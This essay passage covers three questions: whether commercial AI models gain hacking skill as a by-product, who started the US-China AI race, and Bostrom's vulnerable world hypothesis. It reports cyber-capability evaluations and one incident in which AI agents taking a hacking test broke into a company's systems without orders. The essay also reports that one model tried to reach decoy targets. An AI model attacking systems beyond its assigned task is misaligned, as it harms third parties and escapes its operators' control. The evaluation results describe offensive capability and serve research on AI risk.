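Drones could also contribute to a catastrophe by threatening nuclear forces. In 2025 Ukraine used small drones to attack Russian strategic bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. If a similar attack made a government fear losing its ability to retaliate, that government might use its nuclear weapons first. Cheap commercial parts would have helped start the disaster, but most of the deaths would come from nuclear weapons that a government had built deliberately.

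## Do AI systems built for commercial work gain weapons-relevant abilities as a by-product?

An AI system that writes and repairs software for paying customers may also be able to break into computer networks. Hacking skill would then be a by-product capability, a harmful ability that a system gains because its general abilities improved, without anyone building it for that harm. Companies that compete to sell programming assistants would also be improving a weapon. A racing drone had to be fitted with explosives to become a weapon, but an AI system may need no such alteration, and using it to hack might take little more than a typed request.

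### Why programming skill carries over to hacking

Much of hacking is ordinary software work. To fix a bug, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, work out when it fails and test that explanation. An attacker does the same, but then uses the flaw to break in instead of fixing it. Security specialists call such a flaw a vulnerability, and code that takes advantage of it an exploit.

To attack a whole network, an attacker also has to plan and complete many steps in order, remember what the earlier ones revealed and recover from mistakes. Customers want the same abilities in an assistant so that it can work on a software project all day without help.

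Small gains in reliability can greatly improve performance on long tasks, so a modest general improvement can turn a system that almost never finishes an attack into one that often does. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a system has the same chance of success at each and cannot retry a failed step. If that chance is 90 per cent, the system completes the whole attack about 3 per cent of the time (0.9^32). If it is 98 per cent, the system succeeds about 52 per cent of the time. These figures are only an illustration, because real systems can retry failed steps and some steps are harder than others.

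Anthropic, an AI company, gave a similar explanation for the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model it announced in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these skills. They describe the skills as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and say the same improvements made the model better at repairing software flaws.

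Models' ability to write exploits improved suddenly. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers asked models to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that its makers had since repaired. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning.

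### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the network, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it access to the network.

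AISI also gives models shorter security tasks and estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the leading models' time horizon was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes in a year at the slower rate and to about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

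The faster estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The estimates for the newest models are much less certain. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of them, so the test is too easy to show their limits.

AISI therefore built harder networks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, it spent five months on one called Zero Energy, which has stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4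 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

The table shows how often each model completed a simulated attack. Cooling Tower is a simulated industrial control system.

| Model | Simulated network | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
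| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The Zero Energy result has large caveats. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The network had automated protection but no security team watching it, and it was much smaller than most companies' networks. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a setup error that let the models reach internal systems they should have had to work towards, though they still had no passwords.

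Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The test may understate what the models can do, since better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve their results.

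### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest danger rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model.

A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

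On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, after tests showed significant advances in programming and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of writing exploits, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore tested it on 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and it still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and wrote working exploits for them.

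OpenAI was judging its own product. A Critical rating delays and restricts sales, but it also advertises the model's power. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also found a large improvement. Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges in tests on real systems, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, so a Critical rating does not mean that Astra can break into every system.

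OpenAI's safeguards are meant to stop both criminal use of the model and attacks the model starts on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI later recreated the conditions with decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. The break-in suggests that an AI system can turn its skills to an attack that nobody ordered, whereas a person has to arm a drone. However, the agents were not ordinary programming assistants, because they had been told to write exploits as part of the test.

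### How much of the skill is unplanned?

Anthropic said only that it did not *explicitly* train Mythos Preview for these abilities, which does not rule out security training. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. Taken literally, that is hard to believe. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text and code, which probably include security manuals and records of past flaws, and realistic programming exercises sometimes involve fixing a security flaw. Anthropic does not publish its training data, so outsiders cannot check how much of this material the model was trained on.

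Developers also work on security deliberately. OpenAI has a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* lists it among the newer models that get further in The Last Ones. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave more than $1 million in AI credits to a security contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Developers have military customers too. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, though these covered much more than hacking.

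Companies publish their results on hacking tests too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen such tests, only one of which explicitly concerns defence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported scores on CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks. A company needs to know what a model can do before deciding whether to release it, so testing doesn't prove that the company trained the model to score highly. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits was one of the main reasons Anthropic limited its release.

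If hacking skill is mostly a by-product, models that are better at ordinary work should also be better at hacking. The overall trends fit this. AISI estimates a doubling time of 4.7 months for security tasks, close to the 4.2 months it estimates for software tasks using data from METR, a research non-profit. But two trends can rise together for separate reasons, as Smith pointed out about rival countries' military budgets. Johnson (2026) reports in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that cheaper models have improved too, so the gains are not limited to the few models that attract the most attention.

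The relationship is weaker between different companies' models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored zero on CyScenarioBench, while Mythos Preview scored 29 per cent, although all three are general-purpose models. The test counts only complete attacks, so a moderate difference in reliability can produce a large difference in scores. Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is another possible exception. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found it well below the leading models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be due to distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If so, a company may be able to copy much of a rival's general skill without matching its skill at hacking.

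Epoch AI's index of hacking tests cannot show by itself whether Mythos Preview's hacking ability was a by-product of general progress or the result of special training. The index put the model about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. That fits the by-product explanation if the model was equally far ahead in general ability, but suggests special training if it was not.

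General improvement in AI models probably explains much of the rise in their hacking skill, and differences in training data and methods may explain why some companies' models hack better than others. The companies foresee this skill, since they measure it before release, but Tieffenbach's example of the doctors shows that foreseeing an outcome is different from intending it.

Airlines would not pay for the precision that missile designers wanted, but companies that buy programming assistants want them to be as skilled as possible. Models would therefore probably keep getting better at hacking even if no military or intelligence agency bought them. This is good evidence that commercial AI systems gain weapons-relevant abilities as a by-product, though it leaves out how the same skill helps defence.

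### Who gets the skill first

Repairing a software flaw and attacking it both start with finding it. In DARPA's contest, which ended in August 2025, seven teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in software. The systems found 54 of the 70 flaws and repaired 43, at $152 per repair, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. DARPA arranged for all seven systems to be free for anyone to use, so the state paid for some of the defence, as it has often paid for weapons.

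Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other organisations, instead of selling it to everyone, so that they could repair their own software first. It also gave them $100 million in credits for this work. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262 per cent above the 2025 level. Epoch AI warns that some of this increase may come from the extra spending rather than the model's greater skill, since earlier models were already good at finding flaws.

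AI systems find software flaws much faster than people repair them. By April 2026, software maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the possible flaws that Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview. People had to check the most serious reports before sending them on, to avoid overwhelming maintainers. After a maintainer publishes a repair, every organisation that uses the software still has to install it, and attackers can study the repair to learn what was wrong. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with flaws in hours, not days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

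Defenders' head start also depends on how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, trail closed ones. When a model runs on a company's own computers, the company can refuse dangerous requests, ban users or withdraw the model, but it loses these controls once other people have copies. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones at security tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

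The gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the test. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the longer simulated attack, it did only as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. A long run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, compared with $85 for either Claude model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model, cost $1.19.

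If a gap of 4 to 7 months applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate does not show whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps, and Kimi K3's poor results suggest that they may take longer to do so. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

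Suppose defenders find a flaw five months before attackers have a model that could find it. A company that installs the repair within a month is safe with four months to spare. A hospital that takes a year still benefits from the early access, but it is exposed for seven months.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, though they accept that attackers may have the advantage for a while. They compare the new models to tools that try to make a program fail by feeding it many random inputs. People once feared that these tools would mainly help attackers, but they are now an important part of defence. Anthropic has an interest in this view because it sells the models, but some independent evidence supports it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI tools to look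 for flaws. Mythos Preview then found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Repeated checking may therefore leave less for attackers to find.

New code will bring new flaws, however, and patching software does not fix a badly arranged network. Attackers also use AI. The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Some older equipment cannot be patched because its makers no longer support it, and the NCSC advises organisations to take such systems offline if they cannot monitor or update them.

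## Did companies or governments start the AI race?

AI companies would probably keep making their systems better at hacking even if no army bought them. That alone is not an arms race, because governments might take little interest. For commercial innovation to have caused an arms race, the companies' work must also have led rival governments to compete. The United States and China are the main test case, because most leading AI companies are there and American politicians and executives often speak of an "AI race" between the two countries.

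### The order of events

Companies cannot have started the AI race if governments were already in it, so the order of events matters. Most of the events below appear in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by Transformer, a publication about AI policy. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...* (Bego, 2026), written for the London policy institute Chatham House, covers the military side.

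| Date | Step | Who acted | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Pentagon starts Project Maven | US government | To bring AI into the military faster |
| July 2017 | China publishes a national AI plan | Chinese government | To become a world leader in AI by 2030 |
| 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3, a large language model | Company | To sell access and pay for research |
| October 2022 | US restricts China's access to advanced chips | US government | To slow China's military modernisation |
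| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Company | To get feedback from users |
| July 2025 | Pentagon signs contracts with four AI companies | US government | To speed up military use of AI |
| July 2025 | White House publishes *Winning the Race* | US government | To achieve "global dominance" in AI |
| February 2026 | Anthropic refuses to lift limits on military use, and the government moves to blacklist it | Company, then US government | Anthropic cited surveillance and autonomous weapons; the Pentagon wanted any lawful use |

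The American and Chinese governments both had plans for AI three years before GPT-3. China's plan quickly alarmed American technology and defence circles. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*.

ChatGPT cannot have caused the chip controls, because it appeared a month after them. GPT-3 may have contributed, since officials paid more attention to AI after its release. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired, warned that the United States was not prepared for Chinese competition. It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

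### Did commercial rivalry draw governments in?

One explanation is that companies competed for customers and investors, their systems improved quickly, and governments then became alarmed. The commercial competition is well documented. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, but in 2019 it set up a company that could offer investors a limited profit, because it needed more money to keep up with richer rivals. Microsoft later invested $13 billion in OpenAI. When Microsoft added AI to its search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that a race had begun, by which he meant a race with Google for the search market.

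US officials' thinking about AI changed after ChatGPT's release. Transformer reports that senior officials in the Biden administration grew more concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It became popular to think that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whichever country had it first. By January 2025, Axios reporters found that every background conversation with President Biden's senior team came back to China.

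In the contest model, each side's spending rises in proportion to the value of the prize. An official who thinks AI is a useful tool, like better radios, will spend moderately to get it. If the official comes to believe that the winner will dominate the world, he will think almost any expense is justified. Commercial progress made that belief more plausible, so companies probably intensified the competition between governments. But they did not create the rivalry, since the United States was already restricting China's access to chips.

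An arms race needs two sides that respond to each other, and it is unclear how much China is competing for AGI. According to Transformer, China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through ordinary industries. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a large state-led AGI project would need. Its five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that want to build AGI, had raised around $2 billion, less than a sixth of what Microsoft alone invested in OpenAI.

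This evidence is useful but not conclusive. A government can leave a secret military programme out of its published plans, and Chinese companies may spend less on large models partly because American export controls have left them short of chips.

Bego suggests reconciling the two pictures by dividing the AI race into three contests: building the most advanced systems, spreading AI through the economy and finding new applications for it. China is better placed in the last two. She also argues that for China, winning means being the best at using AI in its armed forces. They have already experimented with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to make drones more autonomous. The two governments may therefore be competing over military uses of AI, while the contest to build AGI is mainly between American companies.

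### Would governments have raced anyway?

The early dates support a second explanation, that governments saw AI as a strategic technology and would have competed over it whatever companies did. American officials had been asking Silicon Valley for help since the 2010s because they feared that rivals, above all China, were better at using their own commercial technology. The Chinese government expects private companies to help modernise the armed forces under a formal doctrine of "civil–military fusion". Officials in Washington often cite this doctrine as the reason for export controls, since it suggests that the armed forces could use almost anything a Chinese company develops.

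On this view, AI resembles the steam battleship, which gave two existing rivals something new to compete over.

However, governments did not set the pace of development. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Microsoft's multi-year investment in OpenAI was about seven times the 2024 request. Large American technology companies spent more than $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, according to Bego.

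If no company had built a large language model, the Pentagon would still have wanted software to sort through drone footage, and China would still have wanted to lead in AI by 2030. The two governments might well have competed, but probably more slowly and over narrower systems. A government that thought AGI was achievable could have paid to develop it, as the United States paid for the Manhattan Project, but it is hard to see why officials would have thought so this early without the companies' results.

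### Did companies sell the idea of a race?

A third explanation, from an article in Transformer, is that technology companies promoted the idea of a national race with China because it helped them win contracts and avoid regulation. The article draws on a forthcoming paper by its author and three colleagues, and most of the evidence is public statements and spending.

The earliest example dates from 2017, when, according to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate, which was questioning him about a privacy scandal, that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese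 ones.

Companies then used the argument against particular laws. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a group that Meta funds ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million. The fund opposes policies it says would help China gain superiority in AI.

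OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the White House on the 2025 action plan, and brought it into every proposal. It argued that beating China required faster construction of data centres, more use of AI by government, and looser copyright rules for training models. The first two are clearly connected to national competition. Copyright is less closely connected, and looser rules would have saved OpenAI money whether or not China was competing.

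These examples show that companies used the race argument and stood to gain from it. They are much weaker evidence that the argument changed what governments did. Altman failed to convince at least one of the officials he lobbied. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, but in his veto message he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. The White House plan included several things companies had asked for, such as fewer regulations and more government purchases of AI. But President Trump had already revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day in office, so he may not have needed much persuading.

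Companies also used the same argument for opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tighter controls on chip exports, warning that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, called the controls misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The Biden administration's policy was closer to Anthropic's view, and the Trump administration's was closer to Nvidia's. The companies disagreed and each administration chose among them, so companies did not simply impose their wishes.

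The choice was not independent of the companies, though. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had invested in technology companies, Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon. Earlier, Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, had funded research groups that influenced Biden's officials and had given $30 million to OpenAI. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. When people move between companies, foundations and government, it is often unclear which institution acted first.

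Promoting a race may also help to cause one. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict, though they accepted that the talk partly reflected real competition. ÓhÉigeartaigh also co-authored the paper behind the Transformer article, so the two sources are not independent. The China scholar Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its plan. One Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

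This resembles Britain's response to the German battleships that did not exist. If Chinese officials read that the United States is racing for dominance, they have a reason to compete even if they had not planned to. Companies that exaggerated an imagined race to win a contract or defeat a bill could then have contributed to a real one without wanting to.

However, Transformer itself traces the fear of China to the Chinese government's 2017 plan, so companies did not invent that fear. Their influence is easier to see in the policies that followed, especially on regulation and government purchasing, than in the rivalry.

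### AI companies and the armed forces

Many technology companies were once reluctant to work for the military. In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's role in Project Maven, and Google limited its involvement. By 2026 several large American technology companies were openly participating in the project. Bego attributes the change to high military spending, the prestige of the work and growing international tension, which led governments to appeal to companies' patriotism.

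Between 2018 and 2022, the Pentagon signed contracts worth an estimated $53 billion with large technology companies, although much of this was for services other than AI. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give its 3 million staff secure access to commercial models, including those of Google, OpenAI and xAI. Executives from several technology companies have joined the US Army to share their expertise. Military spending has also attracted investors. Defence start-ups with venture capital backing in the United States and Europe raised about $7.7 billion in the first ten months of 2025, more than double the total for 2024.

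Companies and armed forces may come to depend on each other. Bego notes that investors increasingly doubt whether spending on the most advanced AI will pay off. If ordinary customers don't spend enough, companies will have more reason to seek military contracts, and governments that see AI as vital to security may keep the industry in business. Rivalry between states could then prolong a commercial boom that would otherwise end. She also warns that both sides may feel pressure to remove safeguards and deploy systems too early.

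Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned safeguards of this kind. In September 2025, two months after the company signed its Pentagon contract, talks broke down over the use of its Claude models on GenAI.mil, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* (2026). Anthropic would not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei said the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that once it has bought a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that a private supplier should not decide how.

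In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon made the designation under two laws, and the courts have disagreed about them. On 27 August a federal judge in California called one designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) recounts.

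On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it was reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case and that the government urged it to refuse on 18 November.

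The dispute shows that a company can build a system mainly for commercial customers and still have some say over its conversion to military use. Anthropic says the ban has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It could still raise money, however, and on 19 November it listed its shares on the Nasdaq in one of the largest listings in history, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). Its refusal did less to limit the Pentagon, which could use models from Google, OpenAI and xAI instead. When several companies sell similar systems, one company's refusal mostly changes which of them gets the contract.

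### Is "race" the right word?

Companies compete for profit and market share, and they can all do well if the market grows. A company whose share falls from 50 per cent of a $100 million market to 40 per cent of a $200 million market still increases its sales from $50 million to $80 million. States in an arms race, by contrast, want security relative to a rival. If a country's share of the two sides' combined strength falls from 50 to 40 per cent, it is less secure even if its own arsenal has grown.

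Competition between companies gives customers better or cheaper products, but an arms race may leave taxpayers in two rival countries paying for ever larger arsenals without making them safer. A country that loses may also be conquered, while a losing company can close or sell itself to a competitor.

*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the Bennett School at the University of Cambridge, attributes the popularity of the phrase "AI arms race" partly to confusion between competition among companies and competition among countries. The leading American and Chinese companies are in something close to a zero-sum fight for market share, so people are tempted to describe their countries in the same way. But AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and many countries can gain from it at once. The essay argues that the label especially harms countries other than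 the United States and China because it suggests that they must choose a side. They would do better to find out which chips, data centres and models they depend on and where they have advantages.

Scott Alexander uses history to argue against calling AI development a race in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten from when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. He argues that electricity, cars and computers made a few inventors and founders rich but hardly changed the balance of power between countries, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. He argues that a country two years behind in AI has slightly worse AI, just as a country without stealth bombers still has bombers.

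Alexander allows one exception, an AI system that could improve itself so fast that a lead of a few months became an enormous advantage overnight. Arriving first would then matter a great deal, but he thinks such a system would be extremely hard to control because nobody would have time to correct its faults. He therefore accuses some people of contradicting themselves when they dismiss the dangers of AI on the grounds that it is just another technology, and then say that the United States cannot slow down because it must win.

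Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that national leads in ordinary technologies had mattered. One pointed out that the United States dominated car manufacturing from about 1900 until the 1960s, including during both world wars. In World War II, American forces had plenty of trucks while the German army relied heavily on horses. Others replied that Germany was short of oil and had a smaller industrial base, so it would have struggled even with the best car designs. The objection still weakens Alexander's argument, because a lead that lasts sixty years can decide a war before it disappears.

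Another objection to calling AI competition an arms race is that it has no finish line. Scott's *Beyond the Space Race* contrasts it with the space race, in which everyone could see who reached orbit or the Moon first. AI improves continuously, and researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can "win", but it does not rule out an arms race. The Anglo-French naval race had no finish line either, and Huntington still counted it as one.

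Defenders of the comparison reply that commercial and military competition both reward haste. Microsoft's AI search chatbot was threatening users within weeks of its launch in 2023. Boeing hurried to update an airliner because Airbus had a more fuel-efficient one, and it didn't adequately test a new flight-control system. Two of the updated planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Both companies had reasons to hurry that had nothing to do with national security.

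Military leaders may accept even larger risks. Suppose skipping six months of tests on an AI weapon carries a 5 per cent chance of a disastrous accident, while waiting carries a 50 per cent chance of losing a war. A general who considers both outcomes equally bad will skip the tests. If the rival's general reasons the same way, both countries risk an accident and neither gains an advantage.

Companies rarely have to choose between a dangerous product and destruction by an enemy, and they bear some of the cost of their accidents through lawsuits and lost sales. But that cost may be small compared with the harm, especially when the victims are not customers. Bankruptcy also limits how much a company can lose, so it has little financial reason to treat an accident that would kill millions of people as worse than one that would only ruin the company.

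## Can commercial technology lead to catastrophe without any arms race?

Commercial technology could lead to catastrophe without an arms race if a product were cheap and destructive enough for a few people to kill millions with it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes in detail how ordinary technical progress might lead to such a product.

### The urn of inventions

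Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

Nick Bostrom's main example, "easy nukes", begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In reality, an atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. A government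 could close every physics department, but some of the dismissed physicists would work out the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Sooner or later somebody would destroy a city, and others would follow.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something highly illegal, and they cannot reliably solve problems that require them to cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

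He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Is invention like drawing from an urn?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković doubts that Bostrom's urn is a good model of real technology, because someone drawing from an urn cannot see the next ball, whereas engineers build on techniques they already understand. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, that would show where the dangerous ones are before anyone reaches them. Bostrom partly anticipates this objection. He suggests imagining that the balls have textures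 that hint at their colour, and that some are tied together, so that drawing one pulls out others.

Commercial research is not random, because companies look for products that people will buy. This should make purely destructive inventions rarer, but it gives much less protection against dual-use ones, because a company may develop a technology for its usefulness and find out later that it is also dangerous.

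A map might not help in time, either. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) points out that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, since carbon dioxide smothers most flames, and the idea of one sweeping across the planet would seem absurd to them. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once they had learned enough chemistry, one of them could start such a fire.

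Nielsen calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. He roughly defines it as the claim that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain abilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and world government stay as weak as they are now. One possible argument for it is that nature has had billions of years to produce something that destroys all life and has not done so. Nielsen replies that nature has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, and at random, while a person who understands the subject can search for the dangerous ones.

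### Which dangers need rival states?

Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability and names each after an example. Only one of them typically depends on rivalry between states.

| Vulnerability | How civilisation is devastated | Does it need rival states? |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" (Type-1) | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | No |
| "Safe first strike" (Type-2a) | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use destructive weapons | Usually |
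| "Worse global warming" (Type-2b) | Many people each do a little damage for their own benefit | No |
| "Surprising strangelets" (Type-0) | A technology that seemed safe causes a disaster by accident | No |

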